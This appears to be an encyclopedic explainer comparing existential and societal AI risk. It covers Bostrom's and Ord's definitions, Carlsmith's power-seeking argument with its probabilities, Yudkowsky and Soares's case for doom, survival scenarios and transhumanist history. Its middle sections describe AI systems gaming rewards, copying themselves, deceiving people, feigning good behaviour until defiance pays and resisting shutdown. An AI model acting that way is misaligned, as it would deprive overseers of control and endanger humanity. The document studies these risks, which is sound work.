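# Is advanced artificial intelligence an existential threat or a societal one?

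## What do "existential" and "societal" mean in this dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, writing software or planning a journey. Since at least the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that sufficiently advanced machines could kill humanity or permanently take its future out of human hands. Other researchers think this fear is overstated and see the danger in AI's effects on work, politics, safety and the distribution of power. People commonly call the first worry "existential" and the second "societal", but the two words are not opposite ends of one scale.

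### Existential risk and extinction risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave "existential" its technical sense. He sorted risks by scope, as personal, local or global, and by intensity, as endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of coping with it, while a terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom classed existential risks as both global and terminal, because a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

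The second half of that definition depends on a view about what humanity ought to become. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restates it to specify potential for *desirable* development, and requires that the harm reach all, or almost all, future generations. It also lists four ways to lose the future. Humanity could die out early. It could survive but never reach "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for something close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. By this account, it would be an existential catastrophe if progress levelled off for ever somewhat above today's standard of living. Someone who dreads extinction could still see no catastrophe in such a world.

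In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divided existential catastrophe more plainly into three forms. Extinction is "a world without humans". Unrecoverable collapse is "a world without civilization". In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives, but in a terrible form that nobody can ever change. Ord gave examples of the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch. Collapse could be unrecoverable if a catastrophe ruined the environment so badly that the survivors remained foragers for ever. A dystopia could be unrecoverable if a totalitarian regime gained global power and enslaved people with no prospect of escape.

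Extinction risk, the risk that every human dies, is narrower than existential risk. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if the population grew under it.

"Risk" also has a weaker meaning here than many readers expect. Calling AI an existential risk in this sense means that an existential catastrophe from AI has some probability on present evidence, however small. Before the first atomic test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule that out at the time.

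### Loose usage on both sides

Many people in the dispute do not keep to these definitions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from both camps. Joy Buolamwini criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI*, and moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, conflated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks", and contrasted them with risks he called immediate and tangible. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of the gravest outcomes, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article.

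Two further examples on the list are less convincing. Swoboda and colleagues write that Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI lacks a definition of existential risk. They cite a 2024 version, but the original report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), opens with a definition taken from Ord: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They also write that a survey by Dan Hendrycks and others fails to separate "existential" from "catastrophic". But the survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), describes existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or permanent dystopia. Some works on the list do use these terms loosely, but some of the longer ones are more careful than the interviews and opinion pieces.

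Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential" mainly for human extinction, since most of the present discussion is about that. Bostrom noticed the same focus in 2013 but concluded that people were neglecting the other ways to lose the future. The narrow usage fits AI poorly because much of the worry, including Carlsmith's, is about disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to decide its own future. People could survive that loss, so a definition limited to extinction would exclude it. It seems better to use "existential" for the broad idea and "extinction" for the narrower one.

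### Societal risk, and the 2023 Statement

"Societal risk" has no founding text of this kind and is easiest to define by contrast with existential risk. It is a risk of serious harm to many people, or to the institutions they depend on, from which recovery is possible. This can include Bostrom's examples of endurable global disasters, such as a major worldwide recession, a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call risks in the upper part of this range "catastrophic", meaning that they affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, spread widely and still allow eventual recovery. Their AI examples include automation that destabilises whole economies and surveillance that lets a government control hundreds of millions of people.

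"Recovery" in these definitions means the recovery of humanity, which may not include the victims. Bostrom concedes that a war humankind can survive may destroy a persecuted people. Yet in the same essay he calls even the worst disasters of the past, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone who works on present harms might understandably find that a chilling way to rank them.

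The best-known public warning about AI describes extinction as one of several "societal-scale risks". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It called on the world to make preventing extinction by AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

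The word "other" shows that the signatories counted extinction as one societal-scale risk among several. Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) uses "existential threat" and "societal risk" for the same danger in a single sentence. The organisers also had concerns besides extinction. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks, its director, asked governments to confront both immediate problems such as misinformation and the possible threat to human existence.

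The signatories used "societal-scale" to describe the size of a risk. People who call the threat of AI societal *and not* existential usually mean instead that the harm is already here, that society could repair it, or that companies and governments cause it rather than the machines.

### Four differences inside one contrast

The labels *near-term* and *long-term*, also used in this debate, have a similar fault. According to *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), researchers use them for four things at once: how advanced the AI systems are, and how distant, certain and extreme the effects are. Each is a matter of degree, so many reasonable positions fit neither label. The contrast between existential and societal also combines four things: how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how soon it comes and what causes it. Three cases show that these can vary independently. The third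 involves a *misaligned* system, meaning one whose goals or conduct differ from what its makers intended or people would want.

| | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted pandemic | Takeover by a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost work and income for the people it screens out | Anything from a contained outbreak to extinction | Disempowerment of all humanity, possibly extinction |
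| Reversibility | Employers can withdraw the software, though some careers will not recover | Depends on who survives and what they can rebuild | None, if the takeover is permanent |
| Timing | Already happening | Uncertain; depends on biotechnology as well as AI | Uncertain; depends on how capable AI becomes |
| Cause | A flawed system in ordinary use | A person's intention to kill | The system's own goals |

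The hiring case seems to be the clearest example of a present-day harm. Grey and Segerie class it as an individual and local risk, along with self-driving car crashes and leaks of personal data, and they note that a public database already lists over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. But the classification can change with scale. A biased program used by one firm hurts that firm's applicants, but if thousands of firms used it, it could shut a whole group out of a line of work, which is a societal harm on any definition.

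An AI-assisted pandemic fits neither the existential stereotype nor the societal one. In this scenario, a person who wants to kill uses AI to get past the need for expert training, and no machine rebels. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argued that AI assistants could multiply that number by orders of magnitude and raise the risk proportionally. The argument assumes that everyone else is held back mainly by a lack of expertise. They gave some reason to think the other barriers were falling too, since the cost of synthesising genes was halving about every 15 months. To show how fast a pathogen can spread, they noted that about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans had caught omicron, a variant of COVID-19, within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it.

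They concluded that engineered pandemics "could constitute an existential threat to humanity". Grey and Segerie list engineered pandemics among catastrophes that allow recovery. The two classifications need not conflict, because "engineered pandemic" covers a wide range of events. Whether a particular pandemic is existential depends on how many people survive and whether they can rebuild.

The takeover is the most severe and least reversible case, but people can still question whether it would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith distinguishes that claim from the claim that AI systems permanently disempower more or less everyone, and the first does not automatically follow from the second. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord extends the word to new kinds of moral agents that people might create. If the machines went on to build a wonderful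 future, someone who judges catastrophes by the loss of long-term potential might say that less had been lost than it seems. Carlsmith doubts that people can count on such an outcome. He adds that humans may have no deep right to hold power over AI forever, and that sharing it might even be right, provided they choose to do so knowingly and AI does not force it on them.

A permanent loss can also be gradual. Bostrom's 2002 essay describes a class of futures, the "whimpers", in which a technologically advanced civilization slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. In his conversation with Fitch, Ord treated mass unemployment from AI as a "risk factor". It might not be an existential danger in itself, but it would leave humanity less able to deal with one. Some authors go further and hold that such harms could themselves add up to an irreversible loss, which they call accumulative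 risk.

### What kind of machine?

Much of the debate concerns systems more advanced than those in use. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. A *superintelligence* greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. The definition of AGI is vague because people disagree about which tasks to include and how close to human performance a system must come. Some arguments for alarm do not depend on that definition, such as Carlsmith's, which requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion.

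The argument for existential risk requires AI systems to be agents. An *AI agent* plans and takes actions over many steps, usually with software tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A hammer, by contrast, does nothing until somebody uses it. Carlsmith illustrates agency with a traveller who wants to reach New York and therefore buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Given a goal, an AI agent similarly uses its representation of the world to choose steps, then carries them out.

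A system can be misaligned without having agency, great intelligence or malice. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. His wish came true exactly as he had worded it, but it was not what he wanted. The hiring program is misaligned in the same sense if its makers meant it to find good workers and it turns them away. Unlike the system in the takeover case, it has no plans and very little power.

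Grey and Segerie's survey dates from September 2025. By then, steady growth in computing power and training data had made AI systems better at coding and writing, and researchers had seen early cases of systems that followed an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. Several companies said they would build AGI within the decade. The leading systems of late 2026 are more capable than those the survey covered.

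None of these definitions settles whether the threat is real. Whether an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe depends on the machines and on the defences people can put up. How likely that is must be estimated without a record of past cases to rely on. How much it matters is a question of ethics, and what to do about it is a question of politics. People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Two people may both think a takeover is possible but improbable, and one will set it aside while the other, like Bostrom, puts it ahead of nearly everything else because so much would be lost. A third may share Bostrom's ethics and still conclude that the most useful thing a government can do this year is to regulate hiring software.

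## What is the argument that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity?

The argument begins with the goals a very intelligent machine might have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made two claims about such goals that later versions of the argument still use.

### Goals and means

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, a skill that can serve any purpose. He imagines AIs whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thought a machine with a goal like these would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

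On Bostrom's thesis, a brilliant mind might never notice that counting sand is pointless. The thesis can be true even if there are moral truths and anyone who fully grasps them will act on them, as long as a system can plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan his weeks flawlessly. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones people are likely to build.

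*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means are useful for almost any end, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them whatever their final goals. Bostrom, who credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates pi need not value its own survival, but it will produce more digits if it is still running next year, if nobody has changed its goal and if it has more computers.

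A modest goal does not guarantee safety. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximises its chance of success will keep checking if it loses nothing by using the resources and has no better use for them.

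Together, the two claims imply that people are an obstacle to the machine's goal, because they use resources and might switch it off. The pi machine could cooperate with people for years because cooperation yielded the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

### From possible minds to a forecast

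The argument so far covers what certain agents would have reason to do. It must also show that someone will build them and that they would succeed. Carlsmith's 2021 report addresses both points with six premises about the world up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true.

He concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks the harm from most unintended behaviour would stay limited. An AI that runs an electricity grid might wrongly cut off a town in every storm, but engineers could find and fix the fault. Even a nuclear meltdown does not actively resist cleanup, whereas an AI that sought power would work against the people trying to correct it, perhaps with more skill than they had.

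**Possibility.** It will become feasible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are agents that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and that plan using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining more computing power or of people trying to turn them off. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, can plan but has no model of anything beyond the board. Carlsmith drew on forecasts from Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked. In one, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated trends in machine learning, using the human brain as a yardstick, and put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% probability.

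**Incentives.** There will be strong reasons to build such systems. Running a company or a military campaign takes planning and a broad grasp of events, so a machine without these abilities would be unable to do a lot of valuable work. The cheapest way to build a useful system might also produce one that plans, even if no buyer asked for that. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the only cheap tables are flammable, so people who just want tables create an incentive to make flammable ones. Planning could also emerge unintentionally in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. He gave the premise a probability of 80%. Most of the remaining 20% covers the chance that collections of narrow systems could do the work instead.

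**Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that seek power in such ways but still look attractive to use. One reason is that developers must aim at a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system can score well on the stand-in without doing what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated how well a simulated hand grasped an object, and the system learned to place the hand where it only looked like it was grasping the object.

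Even with a perfect measure, a system might learn the wrong goal, because training selects for behaviour rather than the goal behind it. Carlsmith describes a system trained to leave mazes whose exits all have a green arrow. It might learn to look for green arrows, and go to the wrong place when somebody moves the arrow. He gave the premise a 40% probability. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets.

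**Power-seeking.** This premise holds that some of these systems, once in use, will seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Its main support is instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a rudimentary example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The premise also requires people to deploy dangerous systems, and Carlsmith expected the least cautious developers to do so and to put pressure on the rest. He put the probability at 65% rather than higher because earlier accidents might prompt a response and everyone would want to avoid damage on that scale.

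**Disempowerment.** This premise is that the power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. That is far worse than the trillion dollars of damage in the previous premise, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might gain that much power: copying themselves onto other computers, stealing or earning money, paying or deceiving people into helping, weakening institutions, and controlling weapons or automated factories. Humans could lose power even if many systems competed with one another and none ruled the world, much as chimpanzees are powerless though no one person rules them. Systems with long-term goals might also behave well for years after deployment, until open defiance became worth the risk. He gave this premise a 40% probability, because people might contain and correct the failures as they grew.

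Carlsmith put the probability that losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. He saw little reason to expect that greater intelligence alone would give the machines good goals. For example, improving a program built to lose at chess does not make it try to win.

### Working through the numbers

Each figure is the probability of a premise given all the premises above it, so multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises hold. The last column shows the total for someone who is certain of that row's premise and agrees with Carlsmith on the rest.

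| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Halving any one premise halves the total, to 2.6%. Only the two premises at 40%, which concern alignment and recovery from failure, can double without exceeding 100%. Doubling either one raises the total to 10.3%. Someone who doubles both and accepts his other estimates would put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 20.6%.

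Carlsmith did such tests himself. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that splitting an argument into many steps lowers the total, since people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. As a check, he merged the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He would have added a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that the six premises leave out, such as developers building a dangerous system out of curiosity when there is little incentive to.

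In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the premises, so it is unclear which of them he had come to find more likely.

### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think figures like these are far too low. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, every human will die. They argue that most of the steps Carlsmith treats as uncertain should be expected by default, and they do not multiply probabilities to reach their conclusion.

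Their argument starts from the premise that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. A large model is an enormous collection of numbers, which training repeatedly adjusts in whatever direction improves the system's performance. Engineers understand this process, but they did not write the mechanisms it produces and can read very little of them, so there is no line of code where they could look up or correct the system's goals.

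Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost none. Nobody who knew only that evolution favoured well-fed animals could have foreseen demand for a calorie-free sweetener. Similarly, they expect that a system rewarded for being helpful would acquire drives that led to helpful behaviour in training but to other behaviour once the system had more options. Carlsmith also draws on evolution, using birth control as his example, but he calls it an open empirical question how often such mismatches will occur.

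On their account, extinction then follows because few goals would be best served by keeping people alive and well. A superintelligence would have other uses for the energy and matter that people depend on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival, so it would not need to hate anyone to wipe them out.

They also think humanity would get only one try. Developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them only until an AI is able to overpower humanity. After that, methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time on a stronger one. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and to computer security, where an opponent is looking for the one flaw the defender missed. In Carlsmith's scheme, their view is roughly equivalent to setting the probabilities of alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment close to 100%.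 With his other three figures unchanged, the total would be 49%, and nearly all the remaining doubt would be about whether anyone builds such systems by 2070.

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in a 2025 review there that the "one try" argument depends on a sudden leap in capability, an assumption the book does little to defend. If systems improve gradually, she argued, researchers can study each generation and apply the lessons to the next. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that the argument needs no sudden leap. In his view, even if progress is gradual, there will be a first time that AI is able to take over, and people will have had no practice with systems that capable.

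### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive advanced AI. They reduce the argument for doom to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these premises is false. They find four main ways one could be false, and they want sceptics to defend a particular one instead of only criticising stories of doom.

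They count humanity as destroyed if people die out, if the population collapses for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. AI systems holding political power over people who were otherwise free would not count. They look ahead a few thousand years, so their probabilities are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Some researchers think, for instance, that making language models larger will never produce real planning. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this may delay progress for decades, but probably not for millennia. They add that superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level AIs controlling weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous through numbers alone.

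In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last even though governments disagree about the danger and each developer gains by continuing while the others stop. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could plausibly lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But deadly accidents don't always lead to bans; cars are still legal even though crashes kill over a million people a year.

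Powerful AI systems count as *aligned* here if they do not aim to destroy people, even if they don't share human values. Perhaps their only goals concern abstract mathematics, or they leave for space. But developers would find such systems useless and go back to working on ones they could employ. Companies want AI workers that advance the company's interests, often at the expense of other people, and those workers would compete with humans for resources.

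In the last story, *oversight*, dangerous systems exist but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard has a weak point, such as a tired operator or a faulty off-switch, and small risks add up. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be 63%. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when AI's abilities advance faster than the safeguards do.

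To estimate the chance of destruction, they treat the four stories as layers of defence. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so they multiply the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has an even chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working gets one in ten thousand, and a pessimist who gives every layer 10% gets 66%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

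Another of the paper's figures is wrong. For someone who gives each of the four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, it reports a risk of between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. The error does not affect the main conclusion that the risk is probably at least 5%. To get below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed.

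What people should do also depends on which story seems most likely. If AI reaches a technical plateau, nobody needs to prevent a takeover, and safety researchers should turn to lesser harms such as misinformation. If safety depends on alignment, researchers need better training methods, and perhaps people should treat AI systems as partners with rights, so that the systems have less reason for conflict. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest investing in space, where there would be more resources to share. If safety depends on oversight, it will take heavy spending on tools that detect and disable misaligned systems.

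Relying on a cultural plateau is more awkward, because accidents may be what persuades people to impose a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one also spares its victims and may barely change the odds of a ban. But they think safety advocates should prepare to use any accident or near miss to win restrictions. They also see some reason to prefer laws that make developers pay for harm afterwards over licences that developers must obtain before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accident.

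## Why do transhumanists disagree about the danger?

Several of the people who first developed this argument had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. They were *transhumanists*, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of body and mind, for example by ending ageing or copying minds into computers. *Extropianism*, which the philosopher Max More helped found in the late 1980s, was an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism that prized individual freedom and unlimited progress. *Singularitarians* put their hopes in one technology, machines smarter than people. They expected these machines to bring about a "Singularity", a change so great that nobody could predict what would follow, and they wanted to make sure it went well.

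Transhumanists' fear of advanced AI grew out of the same beliefs as their hope. Anyone who expects a machine to abolish death must also think it powerful enough to do enormous harm. Most other people thought such machines were impossible or very remote, so they had no reason to be hopeful or afraid.

Because of this shared ground, transhumanists disagree about less than they seem to. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) reviews Bostrom's 2014 book of the same main title. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that superintelligence is very likely possible, that machines which improve themselves are a likely route to it, and that people could hardly predict what such a machine would do. He partly agrees that its goals would have little in common with human values, but he doubts that this would cause human extinction.

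### From hurry to alarm

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to spread the idea of the Singularity. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." As a teenager, Yudkowsky read an earlier passage by Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message, he recalled deciding that Vinge was right and then thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

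In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list and offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The essay's central argument extrapolates from computing speed, which had been doubling every two years with humans doing the research. If AIs as able as humans took over the work, they would run twice as fast after two years, so they would do the next two years' worth of research in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. The version that Goertzel quotes gives 2021 as the date, and Yudkowsky adds that he would like to do it sooner. The sum is correct, but the argument assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nothing slower than thought, such as building a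 chip factory, holds the process up. The economist Robin Hanson later argued with Yudkowsky at length about how sudden any such runaway would be (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

At the end of the 1990s, Yudkowsky still wanted to reach the Singularity quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to reach it and proposed an institution to pursue them. In July 2000 he and others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent.

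LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to Yudkowsky's posts about the period, dates his change of view to roughly 2000–2003. According to the summaries in *Rationality Reading Group*, he came to think that his big mistake had been to take a mysterious view of morality. At first he considered "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably good for people, only as a contingency plan. Having this fallback let him slowly reconsider the rest of his position.

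Goertzel draws on Yudkowsky's later writings to tell the end of the story. Yudkowsky had known in the abstract for some time that his work might kill everyone, but he had not felt it as he would have felt the danger of holding a gun to somebody's head. Once he did, he resolved not even to outline an AGI design in detail until he was convinced he could avert the risk. He now regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete.

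He still thought superintelligence would be as powerful as he had previously believed, but he no longer assumed that it would have good goals by default. That assumption contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

### Lost posthumanity as a catastrophe

Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, published "Existential Risks" in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the movement's scholarly journal. He worried about extinction, but also that people might never become *posthuman*, with abilities far beyond those of people today. He called one class of existential disaster a "crunch", in which human life continues but something permanently prevents its development into posthumanity. His examples include a world government that halts technological progress for good, and the possibility that the necessary technology proves too difficult to develop. The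 second is a disaster only to someone who regards posthuman life as humanity's proper future.

Bostrom roughly ranked the most likely causes of sudden extinction and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. He imagined people asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turning the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers every cause and class of disaster, so it includes some futures that a person with no wish to be posthuman might find quite acceptable.

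These origins don't discredit the fear of AI, although some critics think they do. People can object to extinction without wanting a posthuman future, and the argument that AI could cause extinction relies only on the premises about machines.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

By 2015 the worry had spread well beyond the mailing lists. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all voiced it in public, and Goertzel thought Bostrom's book was partly responsible. He mainly objected that Bostrom showed that terrible outcomes were possible, then wrote as though he had shown they were likely.

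In 2010, Goertzel criticized what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built without a rigorous theory of friendliness is "almost certain to kill all humans". He accepts the premise that many possible minds would be far more powerful than people and indifferent to them, but he is unsure that such minds would harm people, because they might find somewhere more interesting to go. He mainly disputes that the minds people actually build will be indifferent. The institute's supporters often said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel replies that engineers will design and teach the first AGIs rather than pick them at random, and that this history will influence the machines' successors.

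Goertzel is scathing about the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. The laws of thermodynamics, he says, allow in principle for a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He finds the instrumental convergence thesis too vague to argue with. Bostrom says that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek things like survival and resources, which could mean 10% of them or 0.01%. Goertzel also points out that Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", though Goertzel reads it as arguing only that doom is plausible.

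This seems a fair criticism of how people often presented the argument up to 2015. It has less force against Carlsmith, who puts a probability on every step. Yudkowsky and Soares also no longer rely on random minds, since their argument about training applies even to a system with human teachers.

Goertzel's own reasoning also has a gap, because an outcome that nobody has shown to be likely may still be likely. He says the odds of AGI killing everyone are "not that high" but gives no figure, and he admits that he cannot prove his intuition that building AGI will do more good than harm. He also mentions, without really answering, Bostrom's probable reply that even a small chance of so large a loss would justify strong precautions.

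### Does the danger belong to one kind of design?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky often picture an intelligent system as a *reward-maximiser*, a machine that chooses the actions it expects to score highest against a fixed goal. If somebody tells it to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. Goertzel thinks such examples count against some crude ways of building AI but prove little about AI in general.

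Goertzel prefers the idea of *open-ended intelligence*, which he takes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many different agents interact and become increasingly coordinated, with no goal set in advance. They see it in evolution, the growth of brains, beehives and slime moulds. An open-ended intelligence can have goals, but it also revises them, drops them and invents new ones. Goertzel compares this with growing up, when children get better at getting what they wanted at the age of two but also come to care about different things. A machine that had to maximise its original goal for ever could not develop in this way.

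Goertzel had already raised this idea with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, discussed a machine that could best achieve its goal by reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called that a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, and that the machine would probably not change it. A machine that judges its options by how many Mickey Mouses they produce has no reason to adopt a goal that would produce fewer.

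Goertzel had two answers. First, working out everything from explicit goals takes a great deal of computing, so a real system would rely partly on other processes, which might shift it from some goals to others. Second, a system that could revise its goals as it learned about the world would be very unlikely to settle on the Mickey Mouse goal. He conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view.

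In his 2015 review he added an argument from competition. Suppose one AI can build any successor it likes, while a rival builds only successors that share its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it should usually win. Self-preservation may therefore be a weakness in a superintelligence, and Bostrom may have been wrong to expect it in almost all of them.

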